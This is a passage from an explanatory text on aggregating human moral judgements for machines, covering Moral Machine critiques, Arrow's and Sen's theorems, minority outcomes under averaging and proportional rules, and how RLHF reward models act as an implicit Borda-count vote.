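Visitors to the Moral Machine website had to choose which group would die. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, also gave people the option of having the car treat the two groups equally. Most participants chose that option for distinctions between people, such as gender or social status.

This result does not have to contradict the original one. A person might save the woman if forced to pick, and still think that a car should not take gender into account. The first answer ranks two outcomes, while the second concerns which reasons a car may act on, as does the German rule against distinctions based on personal features. The crash system built on the website's data used only the first kind of answer, so it gives weight to gender when choosing whom to save, even though many people might not want a car to do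 that.

Awad and colleagues defended their experiment in a published reply. Forced choices have a use, because a car that is about to crash cannot abstain, and an option to treat everyone equally may attract people who want to avoid an unpleasant question. But a car could treat people equally by choosing at random or following a rule that ignores who they are, so a survey without this option excludes a workable policy.

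Jaques (2019) objects in *Why the Moral Machine Is a Monster* that the website presents the wrong kind of decision. A visitor chooses between two victims in one accident, but a manufacturer that programs thousands of cars is choosing a policy. If a car must hit either an executive or a homeless person, one person dies under either choice. But a policy of sparing executives before homeless people would permanently expose homeless people to greater danger on every street and officially endorse the idea that their lives matter less. Neither effect appears in a picture of one crash, so a person could spare the executive in the picture and reject the policy without contradiction.

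Researchers could answer much of this objection by asking about policies directly. They would then have to describe how each policy affects traffic and the people it disadvantages. This is much harder than drawing two groups of pedestrians, and people may disagree about what the effects are.

LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, criticises the use of dilemmas to test whether a machine is ethical. Philosophers invented cases such as the runaway trolley to find out which details change our judgements and to challenge moral theories. The cases are useful for this because people disagree about them. A test, however, needs correct answers, and a dilemma does not supply any. A machine that scores well has matched the answers people gave, which is useful if the goal is to predict those answers but does not show that the machine acts ethically. The objection does not rule out using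 dilemmas to study people, which was the original purpose of the Moral Machine.

### The case against preferences as the target

All of these problems concern how to find out what people prefer. Some critics argue that preferences would be the wrong target even if a designer could measure them perfectly. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make this argument about both AI systems and institutions such as markets. They define a preference as a ranking of options that contains no information about where it came from or what justifies it.

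The first objection is that such a ranking mixes values with everything else that affects behaviour. If someone puts her career before her relationships, the ranking is the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to pressure from her family. Someone who scrolls through social media for hours because he cannot stop appears to want to do so.

They also object that a ranking omits reasons, which matter most when a machine faces a new case. In the kidney interviews, some participants counted past drinking against a patient because it might predict how well the patient would look after a new kidney. Others thought that people who had damaged their own health deserved lower priority. Both groups would choose the lighter drinker in a survey, so a model would give drinking the same weight for both. Suppose a heavy drinker has completed treatment and is very unlikely to relapse. The first group's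 reason no longer applies, but the second group's still does. The model has no information with which to distinguish the two groups.

The same omission affects disagreements between groups. One group may defend free speech because it helps people find the truth, while another wants to limit harmful speech because it threatens people's dignity and safety. Each can answer the other's reasons and may revise its view. A preference model records only two opposite rankings, as if the groups differed in taste. Edelman and colleagues add that it would record the change from accepting slavery to rejecting it as just another shift in preferences, not as progress.

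Their last objection is that people do not always decide by ranking outcomes for themselves. Someone may vote because she asks what would happen if everybody stayed at home, and a nurse may do something because her role requires it.

Zhi-Xuan, a core contributor to that paper, also led *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2025). It adds that some values may be incommensurable, meaning that they share no common scale, and that a single score for each option would then misrepresent what the person thinks. It proposes that designers align an AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as assistant, and that the people affected should agree on those standards.

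Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which record what a value is about and how it relates to other values and to reasons. They describe an existing method in which a language model interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The model asks people what they would pay attention to when deciding how to respond. They may then find that they agree on some of it, such as kindness and support, whereas ranking "keep the baby" against "have an abortion" would only divide them.

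Proponents of thick models acknowledge that the models are still mostly theoretical and that few implementations exist. They compare the models to a grammar, which limits the form of a value without dictating its content. But one version excludes anything that is only a means to something else, such as acquiring wealth. That rule would exclude a value held by someone who sincerely regards building a fortune as part of a good life. People have to write these rules, just as they have to choose the features in a preference model.

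### The defence of preferences

The strongest defence of preferences is that they can include more than recorded choices such as clicks. Economists already exclude choices that people make under conditions such as addiction. Philosophers have proposed using "laundered" preferences, which are those people would have without bias or ignorance, and preferences about one's own preferences, such as a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes. People can also have preferences about policies and about which reasons a machine may use. Under this broad definition, preferences include considered judgements, and most of the examples used against them are objections to measuring them carelessly.

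A defender of using preferences can add that a machine allocating one kidney between two patients must eventually rank them or call a tie, however rich its account of people's values. This approach leaves the ranking to the people consulted. If designers may set aside what people say they want on the grounds that it does not reflect their real values, they can easily end up substituting their own views.

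Edelman and colleagues reply that laundering preferences requires outside standards. Someone must decide which information is relevant, which influences count as distortions and when a person has reflected enough, because a ranking of options doesn't determine these things. They also point out that the number of possible comparisons is infinite, so a researcher who wants to know whether someone values integrity already needs an idea of what integrity is to choose which comparisons to ask about.

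This reply refutes the claim that preferences are a neutral foundation for machine ethics. It does not show that designers should stop collecting preferences, because thick models also depend on outside standards. Designers can still make the more modest claim that preferences are evidence about people's values, as long as they state openly which answers they discard and why.

### What better elicitation can cure

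On this view, much depends on how far researchers can improve the evidence. With existing methods, they can repeat the hard questions on different days, offer options such as "treat them equally" and "I can't decide", and ask about policies as well as single cases. They can also add thresholds to their models, show people their own contradictions and record their reasons. The food project did some of this.

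Questioning people over several sessions takes a lot of their time, and many drop out. Of the 1,227 participants in *Moral Change or Noise?* who passed the attention checks, only 132 completed all five sessions. The people who remain may differ from those who leave, so a designer who wants more reliable answers may have to accept a less representative group.

Other faults would remain after any number of sessions. A person may know all the facts, have thought about them for weeks, and still be torn between the patient who would live longer and the patient who has waited longer. That person may have no hidden preference that a better question could reveal, but the hospital must still give the kidney to someone. Better questions also cannot settle which influences count as distortions, because people disagree about that too, and asking them produces more answers that somebody has to interpret.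 It is a separate question whether even a fully considered judgement would have authority over the people it affects.

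## Combining conflicting judgements

Even with an accurate model of every voter, a designer has to turn conflicting rankings into one decision. In the life raft example, the same 19 voters chose three different winners under three voting rules, and three voters with individually consistent rankings produced a majority cycle. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule can avoid every problem of this kind.

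### Arrow's theorem

Arrow considered rules that take everyone's rankings and return a ranking for the whole group. He asked for five things:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible profile.
- Pareto: if every voter ranks A above B, the group does too.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each voter ranks A against B.
- Transitivity: if the group ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
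- No dictator: there is no single voter whose strict preferences the group always follows.

With three or more alternatives, no rule meets all five conditions.

The majority cycle is the core of the proof. A set of voters is decisive if the group's ranking follows theirs whenever they all agree about two alternatives. By the Pareto condition, all the voters together are decisive. Suppose a decisive set is split in two. The first part ranks A over B over C, the second ranks B over C over A, and everyone outside the set ranks C over A over B. Both parts prefer B to C, so the group must rank B above C. If the group also ranks A above C, it agrees with the first part against everybody else. If it doesn't, then by transitivity it ranks B above A, which agrees with the second part against everybody else. Independence means the same result holds however people rank the remaining alternative, and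 a further step shows that voters who can win one such contest alone can win all of them. One of the two parts is therefore decisive. Repeating the split eventually leaves a single decisive voter, who is a dictator.

Each familiar rule fails one of the conditions. Majority comparisons fail transitivity, and the Borda count fails independence. In the life raft example, C won the Borda count with 21 points and B came second with 20. If the two voters who ranked C over A over B switch to C over B over A, B rises to 22 points and wins, even though each voter ranks B and C in the same order as before.

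Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2025), in *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, call independence the main cause of Arrow's result. They cite earlier findings that the Borda count satisfies independence more often than Copeland's rule, which satisfies it more often than plurality. They also tested neural networks as voting rules. Networks trained to copy standard rules did so accurately but often violated anonymity, so the winner could depend on which voter held which opinion. When networks were instead trained to satisfy the conditions as often as possible, they learned new rules that frequently did better than existing ones, though Arrow's theorem guarantees that no rule can always satisfy them all. A public body would also have trouble explaining such a rule to the people who lose under it.

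### Ways round the theorem

One way to avoid cycles is to restrict the preferences the rule must handle. Suppose the food charity's voters disagree only about how far a volunteer should drive to reach a poorer neighbourhood. Each voter has a favourite distance and likes other distances less the further they are from it. With an odd number of voters, majority comparisons cannot form a cycle, and the middle voter's favourite beats every other distance. But most moral dilemmas involve more than one scale. Suppose group A has the most people in danger, followed by B, then C. B has the best chance of rescue, followed by C, then A. C has the most children, followed by A, then B. Three voters who each care about only one feature, and a different one each, will recreate the cycle, even though a linear model describes each of them perfectly.

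A second way is to use the strength of people's preferences. Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only rankings. If a machine also knows how much each person values each outcome, on a common scale, it can choose the outcome with the highest total. The totals for A and B depend only on how people value those two outcomes, so this method satisfies independence, transitivity and the Pareto condition without creating a dictator. Averaging everyone's weights is equivalent. The difficulty is finding a common scale. The crash system bases its scale on the noise in people's answers, which gives consistent voters more influence.

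*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* develops this approach for people whose values are linear in the features. It derives methods that maximise total welfare while limiting the harm to any individual or group. A designer can use them to rule out a policy that helps most people slightly by hurting a few badly, but someone has to decide how much harm to allow.

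The machine can pick one voter at random and follow that person's ranking. The ranking is always consistent, and every voter has an equal chance of being the dictator, but the same set of votes can produce different answers.

Finally, designers can drop the independence condition, which most election methods don't meet either. The winner can then depend on which losing options are on the list, and in a machine, the planning software generates that list.

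### Does the theorem rule out aligning AI with everyone?

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applies Arrow's theorem to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model to produce the kind of answers people prefer when they compare its outputs. He concludes that no unique voting rule can align an AI system through a democratic process.

It does follow that developers who combine rankings have to give up at least one of Arrow's conditions, and that two companies with identical raters could produce different models because they gave up different ones. In Mishra's example of this, 30% of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C; 45% rank them B, C, A; and 25% rank them C, A, B. B wins if the developers count only first places, but if they eliminate C, which has the fewest, A wins the runoff with 55%. (Mishra's text seems to swap these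 two results.) In head-to-head comparisons, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Mishra recommends that companies publish their voting rule, which would at least let outsiders see which condition they gave up.

Some rules may still be acceptable despite the theorem, just as they may be in elections with three candidates. The theorem also applies only to methods that ignore how strongly people prefer one option to another. Mishra assumes that each rater's ranking comes from a numerical reward function, but his voting rules use only the ranking.

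His stronger claim, that aligning one system with all users is impossible, relies on a theorem by Amartya Sen. Sen proved that no rule can work for every profile, satisfy the Pareto condition, and give at least two people the final say over one private matter each. His example has two men, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of a racy novel. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, would next prefer to read it himself, and would least like it to go unread. If each man has the final say over his own reading, the rule must rank nobody reading the novel above Prude reading it, and Lewd reading it above nobody reading it. Lewd therefore reads it, even though both men would prefer Prude to, which violates the Pareto condition.

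Mishra adapts the example to two raters and three statements about whether a political party is fascist, but he changes the second rater's ranking, which removes the conflict. The raters' private rights lead to the statement that the party is not fascist, and there is no other statement that both prefer to it.

Sen's theorem is still correct, but it shows only that the conditions clash for some combinations of preferences, so it does not support Mishra's conclusion that any system trained in this way will be misaligned with every user in some respect. The clash in Sen's example arises because each man cares what the other reads. A chatbot can give different answers to different people, so it can respect many private preferences at once if users don't mind what others are told. Mishra's proposal, a family of models for particular groups and tasks, makes use of this. Giving different answers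 to different people does not help with a self-driving car, whose choice affects everyone in the crash.

*Representative Social Choice* (2024) reports more mixed results for methods that use only a sample of people's opinions on a sample of issues. It proves positive results on how well these methods generalise, but also impossibility results similar to Arrow's. It treats the impossibility results as trade-offs between fairness and utility that designers should manage openly.

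### One society or several groups

The common voting rules agree on the crash system's summary model because it represents society as random variation around one set of weights. This means that, of any two outcomes, one always swap-dominates the other.

This pattern breaks down when voters form distinct groups. Suppose that 55% of voters rank A over B over C and 45% rank B over C over A. Plurality and Copeland's rule choose A, because a majority ranks it first. The Borda count chooses B, by 145 points to 110 per 100 voters, because nobody ranks B last. Neither A nor B swap-dominates the other, because the ranking A, B, C is more common than B, A, C, but B, C, A is more common than A, C, B. The theorem about the summary model therefore does not apply to them.

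A single set of weights also doesn't show who disagrees with whom. Voters might favour A over B 55% of the time overall because each of them wavers and prefers A 55% of the time. A machine that always chooses A will then disappoint each voter some of the time. But the same overall figure could come from 55% of voters who always prefer A and 45% who always prefer B, in which case the machine will disappoint the same 45% every time.

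### What averaging does to a minority

Feffer and colleagues examined averaging in a society of two groups. Everyone within a group has the same weights, and both groups' weight vectors have the same length, so neither group gains influence by answering more consistently. The differences between outcomes are spread evenly over all directions, so any two sets of weights give different answers in a share of cases equal to the angle between them divided by 180°.

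Suppose the majority cares only about the number of lives saved, with weights (1, 0), and a 20% minority cares only about lawful crossing, with weights (0, 1). The angle is 90°, so they disagree about half of all cases. The averaged weights are

0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 1) = (0.8, 0.2)

This vector lies at an angle of arctan(0.2/0.8), about 14.0°, from the majority's weights. Whenever the machine's choice differs from the majority's, it matches the minority's, so the minority gets its way in 14.0/90, or about 15.6%, of disputes. For a 40% minority, the angle is arctan(0.4/0.6), about 33.7°, and the share is 37.4%.

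The same formula gives the results for other angles:

| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Disputes won by a 20% minority | Disputes won by a 40% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 18.2% | 39.0% |
| 90° | 50% | 15.6% | 37.4% |
| 120° | 67% | 11.6% | 34.1% |
| 150° | 83% | 6.0% | 25.5% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Averaging always gives the minority less than its proportional share. The shortfall is small when the minority agrees with the majority about most things, and it grows with disagreement until a minority with opposite values gets nothing. Averaging is still better for minorities than a separate majority vote on each pair of outcomes, under which the 20% would lose every dispute at any angle.

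Real groups are not this uniform, and real cases are not spread evenly across all directions. Baharav and colleagues found that people's weights in the Moral Machine data were mostly similar, which corresponds to the top of the table. Feffer and colleagues chose the simple model to isolate a fault in averaging, and they argue that the fault remains when members of a group differ.

### When voters exaggerate

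The table assumes that everyone is honest. In the right-angle example, the 20% minority could also claim to dislike saving lives. This would turn the average as far as possible from the majority's reported weights, by about 14.5° instead of 14.0°, and raise the minority's share of disputes to 16.1%.

The majority has a much better trick. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can report weights that make the average point exactly where it wants. Here it could claim the weights (0.968, −0.25), as if it opposed lawful crossing, when in truth it doesn't care. If the minority reports (0, 1), the average is

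0.8 × (0.968, −0.25) + 0.2 × (0, 1) = (0.775, 0)

The machine now ignores lawful crossing completely. The majority has everything it wants, and the minority cannot improve its result by changing its report. Feffer and colleagues proved that the majority wins all disputes in any stable outcome, meaning one where neither group can do better by changing its report alone. If the groups are close in size and almost opposed, there is no stable outcome. For a 40% minority, this happens once the angle reaches about 138°.

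Feffer and colleagues argue informally that individuals would exaggerate in the same way without conspiring, if they knew the groups' sizes and the direction of the average. Visitors to the Moral Machine didn't know these things, and they had no reason to exaggerate because no car was going to act on their answers. If cars did act on them, campaign groups could publish instructions for answering the questions or recruit extra voters.

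### Medians and lotteries

To discourage exaggeration, a designer could replace each feature's average weight with the median, which is the middle voter's weight. One person can then no longer gain by reporting an extreme weight, although a coordinated group sometimes can. But in the two-group model, the middle voter always belongs to the majority, so the minority loses every dispute even if everyone is honest, which is worse than averaging.

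Random dictatorship solves both problems. The machine picks a voter at random for each decision and follows that person's weights, so in the long run a 20% minority gets its way in 20% of disputes. Nobody has a reason to lie, because a voter's reported weights matter only when the machine follows them exactly. Freedman's kidney exchange used a similar lottery.

The drawback is that one person's views decide the outcome. The lottery may pick someone whose views almost everyone finds appalling, and two identical crashes may end differently by luck alone. Feffer and colleagues cite economists who rejected such methods for leaving too much to chance, and they doubt that one person's preferences should decide major social questions. They suggest that voting needs to be accompanied by discussion, and that no formula can replace that discussion.

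### Taking turns

A machine that makes many decisions can also give minorities their share without a lottery. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2024) studies rules that take into account which voters got their preferred options in earlier rounds. In each round, voters mark the options they approve of. If a fifth of the voters support a common option in every round, a proportional rule should give them about a fifth of the decisions.

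One such rule is Sequential Phragmén, based on a method that the mathematician Edvard Phragmén proposed in 1894 for electing the Swedish parliament. Each decision creates one unit of load, which the rule divides among supporters of the chosen option. The rule picks the option that keeps the highest load on any voter as low as possible. Suppose four voters always want one thing and a fifth voter always wants another. In the first round, the majority's option would put a load of 0.25 on each of its supporters, while the other option would put a load of 1 on the fifth voter, so the majority wins. The majority also wins the next two rounds, which raise its members' loads to 0.5 and then 0.75. In round four, both options would bring the highest load to 1, and the rule can choose either. If the majority wins again, another win would raise its members' loads to 1.25, so the fifth voter wins round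 five.

Other rules offer stronger guarantees but need to know more in advance:

| Rule | What it must know in advance | Guarantee for a group |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential Phragmén | Nothing | If a share α of the voters agree in a share β of the rounds, at least one of them approves in about α × β of all rounds, though not always the same person |
| Method of Equal Shares | The number of rounds | If they agree in every round, some one member approves about a share α of the decisions |
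| Proportional Approval Voting | All options and votes | Some one member approves about a share α × β of the decisions |

A car cannot know how many crashes lie ahead, so only Sequential Phragmén would suit it.

Chandak and colleagues tested the rules on Moral Machine data. They fitted one preference model to each of 197 countries and let the countries vote in 100 rounds, each with 100 options. Random options produced little disagreement, so they selected ones on which the countries differed. For comparison, they trained a single model on 100 answers from each country. In 84% of rounds, this combined model made the same choice as a simple vote for the most popular option. The proportional rules spread satisfaction much more equally and left the less satisfied countries better off. These results apply to cases selected for disagreement, so they don't show how often countries differ.

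No proportional rule in this setting can remove every incentive to misreport preferences, and the order in which decisions arrive can change the results. These rules also count a voter's win on a trivial decision the same as a win on a vital one.

A further objection applies to crashes. A pedestrian might die because a different group of voters got its way in the previous accident. That is fair to the voters, but the pedestrian has a reasonable complaint that the machine did not treat like cases alike. The objection is weaker for donated food, where taking turns is already commonly seen as fair and a pantry that misses one delivery can receive the next.

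### Deciding what is acceptable

All these methods look for a single best option, but a society may first want to decide which options are acceptable. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* addresses this problem, which it calls collective consent. Each voter gives every option a value and states which ones they find acceptable. The result is a set of permitted options, which may include every option or none.

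*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* gives three grounds for excluding an option: too few people accept it, it imposes a disproportionate burden on a united minority, or a clearly better option exists. Its preferred rule, the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, combines the first two. A group can block an option if every member finds it unacceptable and

(members of the group) / (voters who accept the option) > 1 − b

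where b is the share of all options that every member prefers to this one.

Suppose 100 people consider ten policies for self-driving cars, and 20 of them reject a policy that the other 80 accept. Since 20/80 is 0.25, the 20 can block the policy if they all agree that more than 75% of the policies (1 − 0.25), or at least eight of the ten, are better. If only 60 people accept it, 20/60 is about 0.33, and the 20 need to agree on only seven. If more people reject a policy than accept it, those who reject it can block it without agreeing on anything better.

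The rule permits only options that at least half the voters accept. It also lets a united minority of s voters out of n exclude up to s/(n − s) of the options, whatever the others report. A 20% minority can exclude up to a quarter of the options, and a 40% minority up to two-thirds. A second filter uses majority comparisons to handle cases where some options are clearly better than others. If there is an option that everyone accepts, this filter removes every option that somebody rejects.

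The researchers tested several rules on five kinds of data, including AI answers to ethical questions, kidney allocation and the Moral Machine. A plain majority threshold permitted options that a minority could have blocked with veto power proportional to its size. This happened in 50 of 319 cases about AI answers and 37 of 60 about kidneys, but in none of the 60 Moral Machine cases. In every kidney and Moral Machine case, a purely proportional veto permitted an option that most voters rejected. The Approval-Weighted Veto Core avoided both faults in all cases, as its guarantees require.

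For the kidney and Moral Machine data, the researchers inferred what voters found acceptable from the weights they gave each feature. In the kidney data, where people had reported their own weights, the researchers assumed that a voter accepts any recipient with a positive score. The Moral Machine weights came from forced choices, and a person who picks the less bad of two outcomes has not consented to it. The method also assumes that voters are honest, and it may rule out every option, which would leave a car that is about to crash with no permitted action. It suits policies that a regulator approves in advance better than decisions in an emergency.

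Arrow's independence condition is a problem here too. The paper proves that, given some basic fairness conditions, the only way to judge each option separately is with a fixed approval threshold. A majority threshold gives minorities no veto. The veto rule does, but the veto depends on how many other options they prefer, so a manufacturer could weaken it by adding several terrible policies to the list. If the manufacturer in the example added ten policies that the 20 objectors liked even less than the one they oppose, they would prefer only eight of the 20 policies to that one and could no longer block it.

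## Preference learning in language models as a hidden vote

Developers train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude partly on people's choices between pairs of answers. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the one Mishra analysed with Arrow's theorem. Like the kidney survey, it usually fits one set of scores to everyone's pooled comparisons. If the people comparing answers disagree, no single set of scores can match all their choices, so fitting the scores also combines their judgements. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on which voting rule this amounts to.

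### Comparisons, reward model, training

The developers start by collecting comparisons. A person, usually called an annotator, sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one.

They then fit a reward model, a preference model that scores a language model's answers. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that an annotator prefers answer y to answer z is σ(r(y) − r(z)). Here r is the reward and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. Fitting the model means finding the rewards with the lowest total loss, where each comparison adds

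log(1 + e^(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))

If both answers have the same reward, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen answer's reward is higher by 2, and rises to 2.13 if the rejected answer's reward is higher by 2. The reward model is normally a neural network, so it can also score answers that nobody has compared.

Finally, the developers train the chatbot to give answers with higher rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the ideal case, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

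(original probability) × e^(β × reward)

where a larger β means stronger training. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.3. The answer with the higher reward becomes 1.35 times as likely as the other if β is 1, and about 20 times as likely if β is 10. Strong training can therefore turn a small error in the reward into a large change in behaviour.

### Why the rewards follow the Borda count

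Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the fitted rewards rank answers by the Borda count under ideal conditions, with unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs of answers and a reward model that can give every answer any score. The Borda count gives an answer one point each time a voter ranks a rival below it.

The proof is short. At the lowest possible loss, a small change in any one reward makes no difference, so the derivative with respect to each r(y) is zero. This gives, for every answer y,

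average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y over z)

where P(y over z) is the share of annotators who prefer y to z. The right side is y's actual win rate against a randomly chosen answer, which is its Borda count on a different scale. The left side is the win rate that the model predicts. It is the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer, so an answer with a higher actual win rate must have a higher reward. Siththaranjan and his co-authors add a small penalty on large rewards, which ensures that a minimum exists and does not change the order.

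Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments. The kidney survey illustrates the result, because its fitted scores rank the patient types in the same order as the percentage of comparisons each type won.

The Borda count can reject an option that most people rank first, as with the two groups of voters who split 55 to 45. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people out of five rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Red wins with 7 points to blue's 6 and green's 2, although three of the five rank blue first.

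This can be an advantage when a compromise is better than an answer that many people strongly dislike. But critics of the Borda count say it favours bland options over distinctive ones with both strong support and strong opposition. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this may help explain why some chatbots' answers feel like a safe average. That is plausible, but safety training and the original training text could have the same effect.

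Developers can change the voting rule without intending to. According to Halpern and colleagues, many of them reduce several annotators' opinions about a pair to a single majority label before fitting the reward model. An answer that 51% prefer then counts the same as one that 99% prefer, and the rewards follow Copeland's rule, which favours majority support, instead of the Borda count, which favours breadth of support. In the colour example, this makes blue the winner.

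### How a paraphrase can change the winner

Suppose a chatbot can give answer A or answer B to a moral question, and 60% of annotators prefer A. The developers then add C, a clumsier paraphrase of B. Now 60% rank A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A. The table shows how many annotators prefer each answer to each rival, and the average Borda points each answer receives per annotator.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda score |
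|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

Nobody has changed their mind about A and B, but B now has the highest score because everyone prefers it to its paraphrase, C. If C's reward is set at 0, the fitted Bradley-Terry rewards are about 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of annotators would choose B over A, when only 40% would.

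This matters for language models because developers usually generate the answers with a model, which may produce the same point in many wordings. How often each point appears depends on the model and on how the developers filtered its answers, not on which answer people think is right.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that standard training is sensitive to near-copies of answers and proposed a weighted version. They represent each answer as a point in a space where similar answers are close together. An answer's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other answer, and each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. If someone adds a near-copy of an answer, the two share roughly the original's weight. In one example, three answers at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) in a unit square have weights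 of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a near-copy of the third answer is added at (0.9, 1), the combined weight of those two answers is 0.42, up from 0.375 for the third answer alone, and the weights of the first two fall to 0.34 and 0.24.

The remedy works when annotators are almost indifferent between near-copies. Suppose 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to an unrelated answer D, and 75% prefer B to D. A wins with a Borda score of 1.2, against 1.15 for B. Adding a copy of D that annotators cannot tell from the original raises A's score to 1.8 and B's to 1.9, so B wins, because B does better against D than A does and that comparison now counts twice. If D and its copy each get a weight of one-sixth and A and B keep one-third each, A wins again, with a weighted win rate of 0.567 against 0.55 for B.

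The example with the clumsy paraphrase doesn't meet this condition, because everyone prefers B to C. Even with weights of one-half for A and one-quarter each for B and C, B wins by 0.575 to 0.55. The guarantee also depends on how the designer measures similarity. Two pieces of moral advice may differ only by the word "not", and a measure that places them close together would treat opposite answers as copies.

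Procaccia and his co-authors also tested the method on descriptions of Paris. They used a language model to write the descriptions and to simulate annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With standard training, descriptions about romance had the highest average reward, but adding near-copies put art first. With weighted training, adding the near-copies barely changed the rewards. The researchers point out that the test shows the effect near-copies can have but doesn't measure how common they are in real training data.

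### When everyone prefers the answer with the lower reward

If every annotator prefers one answer to another, the first has the higher Borda count, so under ideal conditions it also gets the higher reward. This guarantee can fail when the reward model is restricted in the scores it can assign. Ge, Halpern and colleagues proved this in 2024 for rewards that are linear in a fixed set of features. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) describes the counterexample.

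Each answer has two features. Say that two-thirds of the annotators value both features equally, with weights (1, 1), while the other third dislike the first feature and ignore the second, with weights (−1, 0). They compare three answers:

| Answer | Features | Value to the two-thirds | Value to the one-third | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 0.94 |
| b | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0.47 |
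| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The groups rank the answers in opposite orders. The linear reward that best fits their comparisons is about 0.47 times the first feature, with no weight on the second. Suppose we add a near-copy of each answer, and c's copy has the features (−0.001, 0.002). Every annotator in both groups values this copy 0.001 more than c, but the copy gets a slightly lower reward because the reward depends almost entirely on the first feature.

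The comparison between c and its copy has almost no effect on the fit because their features are nearly the same. The disputed comparisons between less similar answers determine the weights, and the same weights apply to every pair. A model with a separate score for each answer could raise the copy's reward without changing anything else.

In this example, the reward gap is less than 0.001, so training would hardly change how often the chatbot gives either answer. The theorem shows that even a unanimous preference can be reversed, but not how often reversals happen or how much harm they do.

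Hollender and Kraiczy proved that the failure can persist even with more flexible reward models. Their result covers polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, within certain limits on the size of their weights. For each level of complexity, they construct a set of answers that causes a reversal. Real reward models are much larger than these networks, and their developers often train the features too.

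Hollender and Kraiczy found a more promising remedy in the choice of data. For linear rewards, under some further assumptions, unanimity holds if the differences between compared answers are spread evenly in all directions and have equal length, though the reward can still contradict majority preferences. They think unanimity matters most when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, because a large crowd of annotators will rarely agree completely. If unanimity fails for those two principles, the less helpful and more toxic of two answers gets the higher reward.

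Developers can also change the fitting procedure. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) add a penalty for each unanimous or majority preference that the linear reward gets wrong. On a dataset of real people's preferences, their method produced 16.12% fewer violations than an ordinary linear Bradley-Terry model. They also noticed an incorrect value in the 2024 proof, but they say correcting it doesn't affect the result.

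### Why comparisons do not reveal total welfare

Siththaranjan and his co-authors imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their comparisons of its answers teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out. Most users save a little time, but poorer students may miss their chance of going to college.

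Suppose 20% of users have low incomes. They value an answer that mentions the grant at 1 and an answer without it at 0. The other 80% value the answer without it at 0.05 and the answer that mentions it at 0. The average value is 0.20 with the grant and 0.04 without. If everyone chooses the answer they value more, 80% choose the answer without the grant. But if low-income users valued the information at only 0.1, the average would be 0.02 with the grant and 0.04 without, and everyone would still make the same choices. No training method could therefore determine from these comparisons alone which answer does more good overall.

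Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that, even with unlimited comparisons, no method that always gives the same output for the same data can rank answers by average value in every population. Standard training gets the order right if people's values vary around the average in the same way for every answer, independently and without unusual patterns. It goes wrong when disagreement is concentrated on particular answers, as it is with the Pell Grant.

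The Borda count tends to give less weight to extreme values than an average does. That hurts the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and his co-authors warn that giving more influence to people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous. Average value also ignores how benefits are distributed, so a developer could reasonably want to maximise something else.

Somewhat richer data would help show how people's preferences differ. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons from each annotator can reveal the full mix of preference types in a population, provided the data links both comparisons to the same person. One comparison per person is not enough because, for example, an even split between two answers could mean that everyone is indifferent or that two equally large groups hold strong opposite views. Response times may also indicate how strongly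 people feel, which fits the finding that Moral Machine visitors took longer over close decisions.

### Measuring the loss

Since no method can always find the answer with the highest average value, researchers ask how far below it a method might fall. They assume each annotator values every answer between 0 and 1. A method's distortion is the highest average value any chatbot could achieve divided by the average value the method achieves, in the worst case over all values consistent with the comparisons. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the highest average value.

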